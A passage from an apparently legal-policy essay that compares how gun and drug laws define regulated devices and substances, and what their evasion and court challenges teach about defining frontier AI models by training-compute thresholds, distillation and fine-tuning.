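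The uncertainty became the government's main problem when the dispute over the rule returned to Texas. In August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also ruled on forced-reset triggers and pistol braces, found the same two provisions unconstitutional. To decide whether someone can readily finish an item, the ATF weighs eight factors, which TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists as time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. The list isn't exhaustive, and the agency set no weights or cut-off. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* reports that O'Connor wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition". He also held that the rule violated the Second Amendment, a question the Supreme Court had not considered.

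His order protects only the parts maker Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, including anyone who joins it later, and covers four of the company's products. As of 23 August, the government was still deciding whether to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026).

O'Connor's complaint about vagueness is partly justified, because a maker can study all eight factors and still not know how much work a kit must require to fall outside the rule. The ATF could fix this by setting a limit, such as one hour of work with hand tools, but makers would then have a reason to design kits that take 61 minutes. The open-ended list is harder to design around because makers can't tell exactly where the limit is, which also makes the rule harder to obey.

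The rule itself was a fairly light burden for hobbyists, who could still buy a covered kit from a licensed dealer after a background check. TechSpot notes that people may still make detectable guns for their own use and generally don't have to add serial numbers. The burden is heavier for sellers whose products are near the rule's boundary, because they may commit a crime by misjudging whether a product is covered.

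### Kits with a lawful use

The Buy Build Shoot kit makes only a pistol, but the gun manufacturer Thompson/Center Arms sold a kit that its owner could assemble in two ways, one of which the law restricted. The kit contained the company's Contender pistol, a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. With the stock and the long barrel attached, the pistol became an ordinary rifle. If the owner attached the stock but kept the short pistol barrel, it became a short-barrelled rifle, which needed registration under the National Firearms Act.

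The Act imposed a $200 tax on anyone "making" such a weapon. The Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co* describes the question as whether a manufacturer makes a short-barrelled rifle by packaging these parts together. Thompson/Center paid the tax on one set and sued for a refund to get a court to decide. According to the Supreme Court, the company lost at trial and won on appeal.

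The company won again in the Supreme Court in June 1992. Justice David Souter, writing for three of the five justices who sided with it, accepted that unassembled parts count as a short-barrelled rifle if their only useful purpose is to make one. But the Contender kit also had an obvious lawful use, and the statute didn't settle whether such a kit counted. Because the same definition carries criminal penalties, Souter resolved the doubt in the company's favour, even though this was a tax dispute. Lawyers call this principle the rule of lenity, and Stephen Halbrook, who argued the case for the company, also attributes the result to it.

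This approach covers a kit that has only an unlawful use and leaves out a kit that also has a lawful one. An owner who assembled the Contender the wrong way would still have broken the law, but the company owed nothing for selling a kit that made this easy. Under the government's approach, every buyer who wanted a hunting rifle would have had to register the set and bear a $200 tax because of what another buyer might do. Most accessories that sell widely have lawful uses, as do most tools that people attach to AI models, so a rule limited to kits with no lawful use will often miss the products that matter.

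The challengers in *VanDerStok* also asked for lenity. The Supreme Court refused because it had no doubt that the Act covered at least some kits, though it accepted that borderline cases might be ambiguous. A kit that can be finished in two different forms could be such a case.

Congress used a much stricter rule for machine guns. According to ATF's *National Firearms Act Definitions*, the term includes "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" if one person possesses or controls the parts. The definition applies regardless of what the owner intended or whether the parts have another use. Under this definition, someone with a legal rifle and a box of spare military parts could own a machine gun without assembling it.

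But the clause applies only when one person controls all the parts. Two people who each hold and control only half a set fall outside it until one of them obtains the rest. A supplier who never stocks the last component may also fall outside it. The government would then have to prove that the people involved were acting together, or use a rule that applies to the individual part.

### Accessories that count as machine guns

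The machine-gun definition in § 5845(b) also contains such a rule, so an accessory can count as a machine gun before anyone attaches it to a rifle. A single part counts only if its maker "designed and intended" it "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. A combination of parts must be designed and intended for that purpose, but not solely and exclusively. Whether an accessory consists of one piece or several can therefore change what the government has to prove.

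The ATF applied the looser standard in 1981 to the drop-in auto sear, a small device for AR-15 rifles made up of a mounting body, a sear (a catch that controls when the gun fires), a spring and a pin. The agency found that the device would make certain rifles fire automatically if they already had M16 internal parts, so it ruled that the device itself was a machine gun. Defendants who had sold auto sears later argued that an auto sear couldn't legally be this kind of "combination of parts". The Second Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court in New York, rejected the argument and upheld their convictions.

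Regulating the part itself is the most effective of these techniques when a device has one purpose. Police can seize a box of sears without finding a converted rifle, and prosecutors can charge the supplier as well as the person who fires the gun. It also puts little burden on lawful owners. A pin or spring may help someone build a machine gun, but it has many other uses, so the words "solely and exclusively" keep it legal when sold alone.

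The clause has a serious weakness, though. It covers only accessories that convert a weapon into a *machine gun*, so a court must still apply the trigger definition. Once the Supreme Court had decided that a rifle with a bump stock isn't a machine gun, the bump stock couldn't be a conversion part either, however clearly its maker intended it for rapid fire.

States that copy the federal wording also take on this dependence. A model law from the Justice Department would add conversion devices to a state's definition of a machine gun in terms that mirror the federal ones. At least 11 states had instead banned the devices separately. A separate ban doesn't have to use the federal idea of what the finished weapon is, although a legislature can choose to.

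### Silencers and sound meters

Federal law defines a silencer partly by its effect, as a device for silencing, muffling or reducing the sound of a gunshot. When Innovator Enterprises submitted a muzzle attachment called the Stabilizer Brake for classification, the ATF didn't test it by firing a gun with and without the device, even though the agency has sound meters.

In its September 2012 reply, reproduced in *Innovator Enterprises, Inc. v. Jones*, the ATF listed features found in known silencers, including inner tubes with holes, expansion chambers, baffles, sound-dampening material and end caps. It classified the Stabilizer Brake as a silencer by comparing it with that list. The agency added that it used advanced sound equipment to show what various items could do, but that such tests did "not affect the classification of any item".

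Judge John Bates rejected this in 2014, remarking that a mouse isn't an elephant just because it has a tail, grey skin and four legs. Courthouse News reports that he would normally have respected the ATF's greater experience with firearms. But he found that, even if physical features were a sound basis for the decision, the ATF hadn't rigorously compared this device with real silencers. He sent the case back to the agency, according to Midpage's *Innovator Enterprises, Inc. v. Jones* (2014), so he didn't decide whether the product was a silencer.

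A feature list has advantages for an agency, because an examiner can apply it to a prototype in an afternoon and the result doesn't depend on the choice of gun, ammunition or microphone position. But the agency may end up classifying devices by features that silencers share with other devices, rather than by the effect named in the statute. A brake with expansion chambers might reduce recoil without making the shot any quieter, yet its maker would face the registration rules for silencers. Congress had defined silencers by their function, but the ATF went back to a structural definition when it applied the law.

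Testing doesn't settle every case, though. Silencer law also covers a single part "intended only for use" in assembling a silencer, which may not quiet anything until someone adds the other parts. The gun maker Sig Sauer submitted a rifle with a baffle core, the internal piece of many silencers, permanently attached to its barrel. It told the ATF that the core was a muzzle brake, a device that redirects gas to reduce recoil, and supplied sound tests as support. According to Midpage's *Sig Sauer, Inc. v. Jones* (2015), the agency rejected the tests and relied on the design.

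The ATF's decision on Sig Sauer's part was more defensible than its decision on the Stabilizer Brake, because the question was what the part was for. A part's design is some evidence of its purpose, but measuring the part alone doesn't settle the question. Sig Sauer argued in the First Circuit that the part couldn't be "only" for silencers because it had a second intended use, but the court ruled for the ATF in 2016. A maker therefore can't escape an intent clause merely by naming another use, but the government has to show from the design or the circumstances that the claim isn't credible.

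### Banning a rate of fire

State legislatures addressed bump stocks more directly. Before the Las Vegas shooting in 2017, only California and Iowa banned them and similar devices, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *A Multistate Review of Government Responses to Bump Stocks*. *Bump Stocks*, a summary by the gun-control group Giffords, describes bans in 18 states. Many of these laws refer to the gun's rate of fire, but they compare it with different baselines.

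| State | What a banned device does | Where the wording may cause trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | Raises the rate of fire above the gun's standard rate | A semiautomatic rifle's speed depends on who is shooting |
| Illinois | Is designed to raise the rate above the standard one, and does so | Has the same baseline problem, but leaves out accidental increases |
| Florida | Mimics automatic fire, or beats what a person could do unaided | The limit depends on which person |
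| Delaware | Brings the rate to one that mimics a machine gun's | Slower devices may escape, though bump stocks and trigger cranks have their own bans |
| Nevada | Removes the need for a separate movement for each function of the trigger, and materially speeds up fire or approximates a machine gun | A device that still needs those movements may escape |
| New Jersey | Uses recoil to speed up fire, or works the trigger with a crank | Other mechanisms may escape |

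The figures from the bump stock case show how much a law's coverage depends on the rate of fire it uses for comparison. All six laws should catch a bump stock, which brings an AR-15 to at least 400 rounds a minute. If a new trigger let an ordinary shooter fire 150 rounds a minute instead of the usual 60, Colorado's wording would probably cover it, because the same person would be firing two and a half times as fast. Florida's might not, since a professional can already fire faster unaided. Delaware's ban on rapid-fire devices almost certainly wouldn't, because an M16 fires at least 700 rounds a minute.

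None of the definitions in Giffords' summary gives a number of rounds per minute or specifies who should fire the test shots. Those details hardly matter in prosecuting a bump stock case, but without them the owner of an unusual trigger could be unsure whether it is legal. TheGunMag, the Second Amendment Foundation's magazine, made this kind of objection to a federal bill that would have banned modifications that materially increase a semiautomatic's rate of fire, calling it a ban on any such modification rather than a ban on bump stocks. That is a fair description of wording about effects, and the same breadth lets such wording cover devices that nobody has invented yet. It might also cover a smoother trigger that someone bought for target shooting. Illinois reduces that risk by requiring that the device be designed to speed up fire, a condition that Colorado's definition lacks.

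Most states define devices by both their effects and their mechanisms, and some have had to keep adding to their lists. California's law once covered only burst-fire devices designed to be attached to a rifle, but now also covers devices built into one. Binary triggers fire once when the shooter pulls the trigger and again when the shooter releases it. Connecticut's law deals with them by treating the pull and the reset as one operation. Oregon's 2025 law names forced-reset triggers but also covers other devices that make a gun fire faster than a person could manually.

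Virginia's ban is written around a mechanism. It covers devices that harness recoil so that the trigger resets and the gun continues firing, which is almost the wording of the abandoned federal rule. The legislature passed a bill to cover more devices, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in 2025, according to a news report in the files of the Alaska Legislature. A broad clause based on effect would have covered at least some of those devices without a new bill.

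These laws don't depend on the Supreme Court's reading of the federal definition, so they survived the bump stock ruling. Owners have challenged them on other grounds. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Maryland had to compensate people for the rapid-fire devices it banned, so owners who had bought them legally bore the whole loss.

Good evidence on compliance is scarce. Few owners handed in their bump stocks under the federal ban, and there is little reason to assume that state bans did much better among existing owners. State bans probably have more effect on open sales, because shops are easier to find than devices kept at home. Their effect on use is harder to judge, particularly now that residents can legally buy the same device in a neighbouring state.

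### Redesigning the rifle around the list

State assault-weapon laws show more clearly how manufacturers respond to a list of features. From 2000, California treated a semiautomatic centrefire rifle as an assault weapon if it could take a detachable magazine and had any one of six features, such as a pistol grip, a folding stock or a flash suppressor. Under state regulations, a magazine wasn't detachable if removing it required a tool, and a bullet counted as a tool.

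Manufacturers responded with the "bullet button", a magazine release recessed so that it could be pressed with the tip of a bullet but not with a finger. The magazine still came out almost as quickly, but it no longer legally counted as detachable, so the rifle could keep its pistol grip and other listed features.

California closed this gap in 2016. Under the new laws, a rifle with a listed feature needed a fixed magazine, meaning one that nobody could remove without taking apart the gun's action. People who had legally bought bullet-button rifles had until mid-2018 to register them if they wanted to keep them in that form.

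The industry then worked around the other half of the definition, the list of six features. A rifle with none of them can have an ordinary detachable magazine, so makers now sell "featureless" rifles. These often have a fin on the grip that stops the shooter's thumb from wrapping around it, so the grip no longer meets the state's definition of a pistol grip. The fin makes the rifle more awkward to hold, which was part of the law's purpose and is a real drawback for target shooters. But the rifle still fires the same cartridge once for each pull of the trigger, and its owner can again change magazines with one finger.

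## Should a legal definition describe what a thing is or what it does?

Gun makers designed the featureless rifle to fall outside a structural definition, which lists parts. A functional definition is harder to escape, because moving or removing a part may not change what the product does. But somebody has to find out what each product does, and the ghost-gun and silencer disputes show how much trouble that can cause. Drug law is a second test of the same trade-off, because drug sellers also redesign their products when the law changes.

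### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) gives a posted speed limit as an example of a rule, and a ban on driving at an "unreasonable rate of speed" as an example of a standard, an approach Montana tried from 1995 to 1998. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards, based on the facts of the case.

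*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while a standard costs more to use because everyone who acts under it has to predict the answer and every court has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

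Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds (R − S) / (s − r). As an illustration, if a compute threshold cost a regulator $5 million more to settle than a general standard, but saved $500,000 in testing per decision, it would pay for itself after ten models. Only cases that arise before the rule goes out of date count towards that total, so ageing weakens the economic case for a threshold even if nobody tries to evade it.

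It is tempting to treat structural definitions as rules and functional ones as standards. They often are, but either kind of definition can take either form:

| | Lawmakers settle the line in advance | An official or court settles it case by case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | More than 10^26 operations in training; a chemical named on a list | A chemical structure "substantially similar" to a listed drug's |
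| Functional | A fixed number of rounds a minute; a set score on a named test | Any substance that affects a person's mental functioning; a model with "high impact capabilities" |

A functional rule looks like the best of the four, since it follows the law's purpose and still gives a clear answer, but such rules are rare. A state that defined bump stocks by rounds per minute would also have to specify the gun and the person firing it. Likewise, an AI law with a pass mark would have to specify the scaffold and the token budget. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 percent on the same puzzle games, so a pass mark of 80 would fall between its two scores.

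### Defining robots and AI

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that anyone will find the right definition of a robot or of AI, because the technology changes too fast and it is getting harder to tell people from robots and robots from ordinary machines. They think California defined "bot" so broadly in a law on social media accounts that having a smartphone might make a person count as one. Federal vehicle safety standards are instead too narrow, because they presume a human driver and so could exclude automated drivers that are safer than people.

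The Humanoid ROBOT Act, which Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced in the US Senate in November 2025, is a current example of the problem. In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, Alden and Michael (2026) advise regulating "autonomy, not anatomy". They warn that a definition based on a humanoid shape could exempt a robot with the same security weaknesses because it has wheels instead of legs.

Casey and Lemley's first recommendation is similar. They want laws to regulate behaviour rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". A ban on buying up concert tickets for resale, for example, could apply equally to a person and a program. If a law has to separate robots from everything else, they want courts to decide case by case, using six functional criteria. Where only a written definition will do, they want it to be short-lived and drafted by regulators rather than legislators.

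This is good advice for a law against a particular act, though verbs can become outdated too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American hacking law from the 1980s, prohibits accessing computers without authorisation or in excess of it. Congress wrote it when computers were uncommon, and Insurance Journal (2019) notes that its term "federal interest computers" came to include "a surprisingly large number of refrigerators". The verb was also disputed in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the government had prosecuted a man for searching a database of licence plates for personal reasons, although he had permission to use it. The Supreme Court ruled for him six to three. According to Dickinson, the majority feared that the government's reading would make it a crime to embellish a dating profile, because doing so breaks a website's terms of use.

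Defining an act instead of a thing works better for some AI laws than for others. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the intruder used an AI agent, and no one has to define a frontier model to prosecute it. But SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose duties before any harm has happened, such as publishing a safety framework or assessing a model's risks. Companies need to know in advance whether such a law covers them, so it has to define the kind of thing it applies to, such as a frontier model.

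Dickinson would mostly do without such laws. He argues that lawmakers can't foresee how a technology will develop, that large incumbents tend to capture the rules, and that the general law of negligence, contract and fraud already covers most harms. Courts can extend it one dispute at a time. He also accepts that technology-neutral drafting has limits. The Copyright Act of 1976 wasn't tied to particular technologies, yet video recorders and later streaming produced disputes that Congress hadn't foreseen.

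However, courts aren't obviously faster than legislatures. The dispute over the FRT-15 forced-reset trigger lasted nearly four years and ended in a settlement before any appeals court had ruled. Negligence law also works mainly by compensating people after an injury, so it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty meant to reveal dangers before anyone is hurt.

### Lists of chemicals and tests of effect

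American drug law starts from five lists of drugs, the schedules of the Controlled Substances Act, and either Congress or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add to them. Naming a chemical is about as clear as a legal definition can be, since a laboratory can identify it. But a chemist can alter the molecule slightly and sell a drug that isn't listed.

Congress responded with the Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a close relative of a seriously restricted drug as if it were on the strictest list, provided the seller intends people to consume it. The definition has three clauses: the substance's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a listed drug, its effect on the nervous system is at least substantially similar, or the seller represents or intends it to have such an effect. An "or" joins the last two, but the text doesn't make clear how the first relates to them.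 The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes similar structure and similar effect as alternatives. But in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted for that case that it had to prove both a similar structure and an actual, claimed or intended similar effect.

If either a similar structure or a similar effect is enough, the Act covers any drug that imitates the effect of a listed one, whatever its chemistry. Requiring both protects people who sell a chemical that resembles a listed drug but neither has its effect nor is thought to have it. It also lets chemists avoid the Act by finding an unrelated molecule with the same effect.

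Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, through a video store in Virginia. He labelled some of them "not for human consumption" and others as free of listed drugs and their analogues, to try to use the Act's own wording to avoid liability. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court set the judgment aside because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what a seller must know to be guilty. Prosecutors must show that the seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew which substance it was and so knew the features that make it an analogue. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the mistake had made any difference.

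McFadden also argued that the Act would be too vague without a stricter test of knowledge. The Court answered that the statute was clear, and that a knowledge requirement in any case reduces vagueness, narrows what the law prohibits and limits prosecutors' discretion. Chief Justice Roberts thought knowing a drug's identity shouldn't be enough. He noted that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take recreationally, and challenged readers to say which was controlled.

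An AI law could likewise apply a duty only when a company knows that its system has a dangerous ability. That would make a vague functional definition fairer, but it would also give companies a reason not to test their systems. Drug sellers are less able to remain ignorant in this way, because their customers buy the product for its effect.

The DEA found the Analogue Act harder to use than a list, and tried a broader structural definition for fentanyl. In February 2018 it temporarily placed a class of fentanyl-related substances on the strictest schedule, defined by how a molecule differs from fentanyl. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. Congress extended the order several times, and the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made it permanent.

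Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say the definition is both too broad and too narrow. It may include inactive chemicals and leave out dangerous opioids that are unrelated to fentanyl or modified in ways the order doesn't list. A 2019 bill would instead have covered any drug that activates the same receptor as fentanyl, which is closer to a functional definition but would have included morphine. Other bills offered a fast way to remove substances that turned out to be harmless, much like the EU's rebuttal procedure for AI models. The law that passed has no such procedure.

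Britain went furthest towards a functional definition. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The government wanted to end a "cat and mouse" game in which sellers changed a drug's chemistry whenever Parliament banned it. Coffee and beer also fit the definition, so the Act needs a list of exemptions, which covers caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. Because the list names permitted substances rather than banned ones, sellers can't escape the ban by inventing a new substance.

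The definition held up in court. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide wasn't psychoactive, that it was an exempt medicine, or that testing didn't prove the effect of synthetic cannabinoids. They lost on all these points, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), which also found no evidence that the Act had harmed trade in exempted products.

To prove an effect, a forensic laboratory has to match each suspected drug to a reference sample. If scientists have already tested that compound, the police can reuse the results. If it is new, they have to decide whether a prosecution justifies commissioning the tests. In practice the authorities build up a catalogue of known substances, so the law is cheap to apply to familiar drugs but expensive to apply to the new ones it was supposed to deal with.

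The results were mixed. Within six months, 332 shops had stopped selling the drugs and 31 specialist shops had closed. The Home Office found a considerable fall in adult use, mainly among people aged 16 to 24, but no significant change among children under 16. Street dealers took over much of the trade, and use in prisons stayed high or rose. New substances also kept appearing. The review suggests that chemists still had a reason to avoid the older Misuse of Drugs Act, which has harsher penalties, and were also designing drugs to get round other countries' laws.

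Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a campaign group, presents the review as an admission of extensive failure. The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Neither can be sure how much the Act changed, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no comparison group. Some shops had also closed before it took effect, after pressure from police and local officials, and the government moved several of the drugs to the older Act within months. The best-supported finding is that open sales almost disappeared. Shops, which have an address and something to lose, mostly obeyed a broad law without needing a court to explain it, but street dealers did not.

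### When an agency stretches an old definition

A regulator with an outdated structural definition may try to reinterpret it instead of waiting for a new law, as the ATF did with bump stocks. Several legal doctrines make this hard in the United States.

Fair notice is the constitutional principle that people must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. The rule of lenity, which decided the Thompson/Center case, resolves any remaining doubt about the law's meaning in the defendant's favor. Reinterpreting a law to forbid something previously treated as legal is in tension with both. For example, the ATF had approved bump stocks more than ten times before it announced that owners could go to prison for keeping them.

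Until 2024, a federal agency could also rely on *Chevron* deference, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would probably compare the two definitions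 and choose the one that better fits the statute.

The same would happen if Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who could fill in the details, and an agency decided that a modest model with an elaborate scaffold counted as one. The agency might win, but it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of the term. Most current laws would make that difficult because they define a model by its training, and a scaffold isn't training.

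Congress can avoid much of this by expressly telling an agency to define the term and keep the definition up to date. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department an instruction of this kind, and similar wording in a statute would probably survive *Loper Bright*. But an instruction that lets the agency change the number of operations may not let it count something else. In that case, the agency could lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 as algorithms improved, but couldn't add inference compute or a test of ability to the definition in response to evasion.

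Even a broad instruction from Congress might not give an agency enough authority to change a definition. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The same paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that requires the Commerce Department to keep its definition of a frontier model updated. The department uses compute for ten years, then adds an ability test because small training runs have started to produce very capable systems. A sceptical court could hold that Congress never clearly approved this expansion. To avoid that risk, Congress would have to mention ability tests or assembled systems in the original statute.

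When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to pass, and the Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Gorsuch has proposed a stricter version in which Congress makes all the relevant policy decisions and agencies fill in details. If the Court adopted his view, a statute would be more likely to survive if it named the dangerous abilities it was meant to address.

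Delegated updating can still be slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule, which takes several months to several years, and White House review can add months more. At the nine-month halving rate used earlier, a threshold that was right at the start of a two-year process would be more than six times too high at the end. Congress can shorten this process by statute, and agencies can skip steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on AI chip exports.

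*Loper Bright* applies to federal courts and federal agencies, but the American compute thresholds now in force are in state statutes, and states have their own rules on deference. The case therefore matters most for laws that Congress hasn't yet passed. In Europe, the AI Act expressly lets the Commission amend the compute figure and add to the benchmarks, which gives the Commission a stronger legal basis for such changes than an American agency would have under a statute that doesn't mention them.

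### How far the gun comparison goes

None of the gun or drug cases concerns AI, so comparing them to AI is an inference and not an established legal position. The comparison works best for the first test case, in which a firm wraps a small model in agent software. A scaffold, like a bump stock, is a separate part added to a lawful product, and anyone who checks only the gun's trigger or the model's training compute will find no change.

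Drug law is a closer match for distillation, which creates a new model instead of adding an accessory to the old one. Like a designer drug, the new model reproduces much of the original's effect but has a different technical description. An AI version of the Analogue Act might apply to a small model that learned from a covered one and performs about as well. If it required both conditions, a developer who reached the same performance another way would escape it, just as a chemist can with an unrelated molecule.

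The comparison is weaker here because AI ability is harder to measure than rate of fire. Rate of fire is one quantity, and a rifle with a bump stock fires several times as fast as an ordinary shooter can manage without one. AI ability has no single scale and no obvious gap where a law could set its threshold. The same add-on can help a lot in mathematics and hardly at all in medicine, as AISI found with larger token budgets. A law that defines AI systems by what they do therefore has to name the abilities it covers, and it still has to draw a line through a continuous range. The British drug law faced a similar problem because coffee is mildly psychoactive, and Parliament could solve it with an exemption only because people already agreed that coffee should be legal.

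Gun law is also of little help in understanding how definitions become outdated. An M16 meets the 1934 definition of a machine gun as clearly now as it would have then, and that definition became less effective only when makers designed products around it. Home-made guns are a partial exception, because better tools made them easier to produce after 1968. But gun law has nothing like a numerical threshold that becomes several times too high within a few years even though everyone complies with it.

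A scaffold is also much harder to control than a physical accessory like a bump stock, which has to be manufactured and can be seized by police. Anyone can copy a scaffold at almost no cost, and there is no factory to inspect and nothing to put a serial number on. Running one for a long time does cost money, though, and companies that rent out computing power may notice.

Most AI add-ons also have ordinary uses, so a rule limited to parts with only a forbidden purpose would miss web search, memory and tools for running code. A rule broad enough to include them would cover most of the software industry. Gun law's most effective technique, regulating the part itself, therefore works poorly for AI, except perhaps for a few specialised tools or datasets with no plausible innocent use.

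The difference in penalties favours AI regulators. Someone who misjudges the definition of a machine gun can go to prison for ten years. A company that misjudges SB 53 has usually failed to publish or report something, and faces a civil penalty. Courts generally tolerate more vagueness in a purely civil law, and lenity has little role there. Interpreting a standard costs more, but the companies with these duties have lawyers and can afford it, while a gun owner often can't. This argument is weaker for a law that lets officials halt a model's release, and it doesn't help the private user in the fourth test case.

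A vague functional definition is less of a problem in an AI disclosure law than it was for owners of braced pistols. A legislature can reasonably make companies report on systems that "could" do something dangerous, and reserve exact tests for duties where mistakes would have the worst consequences. Britain did something similar with drugs. It covered most new substances with a broad definition, which made possession an offence only in prison, and moved the more harmful ones to a list with heavier penalties. But sellers still had a reason to design drugs that fell outside the list.

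The lesson about stretching definitions is the one least affected by these differences. The majority in the bump stock case thought the words were clear and didn't rely on lenity, and a court can read a civil statute just as literally. If a law counts only the operations used in training, a regulator who tries to include agent software should expect to lose, however much the software adds to the model's capabilities. To cover assembled systems, the legislature has to include them in the law, or expressly let someone else do so, before the dispute begins.

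## Can rules that count training compute be repaired?

A legislature that wants to keep a compute threshold can lower it or change which operations count towards it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that let a developer get more capability from less training compute, and proposes a correction for each. The paper predates President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, so its American proposals are amendments to that order.

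| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 14.4 percent more training gives a detectable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, for instance by distillation | Saves up to about 90 percent of training compute | Cover the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower |
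| Expanding a smaller model | Saves 20 to 76 percent | Cut the threshold for expanded models to a half, or to a fifth to be cautious |
| Extra inference | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 99 percent of training compute | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. They also leave out scaffolds.

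### Fine-tuning and expansion

A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, train it again on general data, and argue that the second run is fine-tuning, which Executive Order 14110 didn't mention. The obvious repair is to count the compute from both runs. Pistillo and Villalobos object, much as Heim and Koessler did, that most fine-tuning is too small and too common to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

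They look instead for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. In the scaling law they use, prediction error falls in proportion to compute^(−0.15). Measured error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they want a fall of 2 percent before they call it an improvement. That takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4 percent more, which they round up to 15. Fine-tuning above that level would count, whether it happened in one run or several.

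This figure marks where a general improvement becomes visible above the noise, which has little to do with danger. The paper's chart includes three families of fine-tuned models that scored higher on tests after less than 10 percent extra compute, and the paper cites a method that improved performance drastically with 0.1 to 1 percent. It responds that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities, but a law about catastrophic risk is mostly concerned with narrow ones, such as hacking.

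The 15 percent rule also has an abrupt cutoff. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuned with 14 percent more has used about 1.03 × 10^26, but the rule would still treat it as below the American threshold. The paper's claim that the rule would bring in models of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is also wrong, because adding 15 percent gives only about 1.7 × 10^25.

California and New York simply add up all the training compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text that replaced the original law in March 2026, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this definition as copied almost word for word from California's SB 53. For a single developer working on its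 own model, this rule is better than Pistillo and Villalobos's because the developer knows the figures, small additions barely change the total, and there is no cutoff at which the count suddenly jumps.

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a small trained model. The bigger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it already works. Most of the evidence for savings comes from small, old language models such as BERT and GPT-2. The highest saving, 76 percent, was for an image model, and the same study found savings of 39 and 60 percent for two language models.

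Under the proposed correction, the EU threshold for an expanded model would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The example model, at 6 × 10^24, would be covered if its developer had grown it from a smaller model and exempt if the developer had trained it from scratch. That is fair if the expanded model is as capable as one trained from scratch above the ordinary threshold of 10^25, but the regulator would need to know how the developer built it. A special rule hardly seems worthwhile, because even a 76 percent saving reduces compute only by a factor of about four. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, ordinary progress in algorithms produces the same reduction in 18 months.

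### Distillation

Distillation saves more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos group it with kickstarting and reincarnation, in which an already trained agent helps train a new one, and estimate that all three can cut training compute about tenfold. The evidence for kickstarting is reasonably direct, since the new agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. The evidence for distillation is weaker, because several of their examples show only that the student was smaller than its teacher or took less compute to train, not that it was as good. In the one controlled comparison they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

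Their first correction would cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold. This deals with a developer who trains a large model, never releases it, and sells only a small one distilled from it. Taken literally, though, it would also cover a toy model that learned a little from a frontier one. Their alternative, a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, would cover too few models. The small model in the third test case used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still below the lowered EU threshold of 10^24.

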